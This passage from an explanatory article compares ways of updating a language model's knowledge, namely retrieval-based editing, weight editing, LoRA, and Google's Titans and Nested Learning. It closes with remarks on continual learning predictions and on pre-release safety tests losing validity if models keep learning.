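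With this approach, the model computes the same function as before, and the new information changes only its input. When the program retrieves nothing, the answer stays the same. Retrieval still has to identify which questions a new fact is relevant to, just as GRACE does, but a mistake does less harm because the model can ignore a passage that doesn't help. The model also processes the passage like any other text, so it can use the fact in its reasoning. This probably explains why SCR got 45% of the consequences right after a series of edits, while AlphaEdit got 8%.

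Ren and colleagues found that retrieval makes every answer slower, because the program has to search and the model has to process a longer prompt. They also found that an edit to the weights takes longer to make but doesn't slow later answers. Retrieval also depends on how well the model evaluates the retrieved text. Anand's results suggest that editing the weights can weaken this ability, so a company that combines the two methods can't assume that they won't interfere with each other.

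For larger changes, developers continue training on a mixture of old and new data or use LoRA. *Transformer* compares LoRA to notes stuck into a cookbook, which are fine for small changes but won't turn it into a motorcycle repair manual. Google has proposed designs that keep learning while in use. Titans, from December 2024, has a small memory network that updates its own weights when it meets surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. The model built on it, HOPE, has at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thinks Nested Learning probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less".

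Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that someone would solve continual learning satisfactorily in 2026. The year's experiments with edits and memory layers have not achieved that, but they have shown more precisely how repeated edits do damage, and that a small existing model can be rebuilt to forget less. Frozen weights also have a safety advantage. The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos that if a model keeps learning after its release, the safety tests it passed beforehand may no longer be valid.
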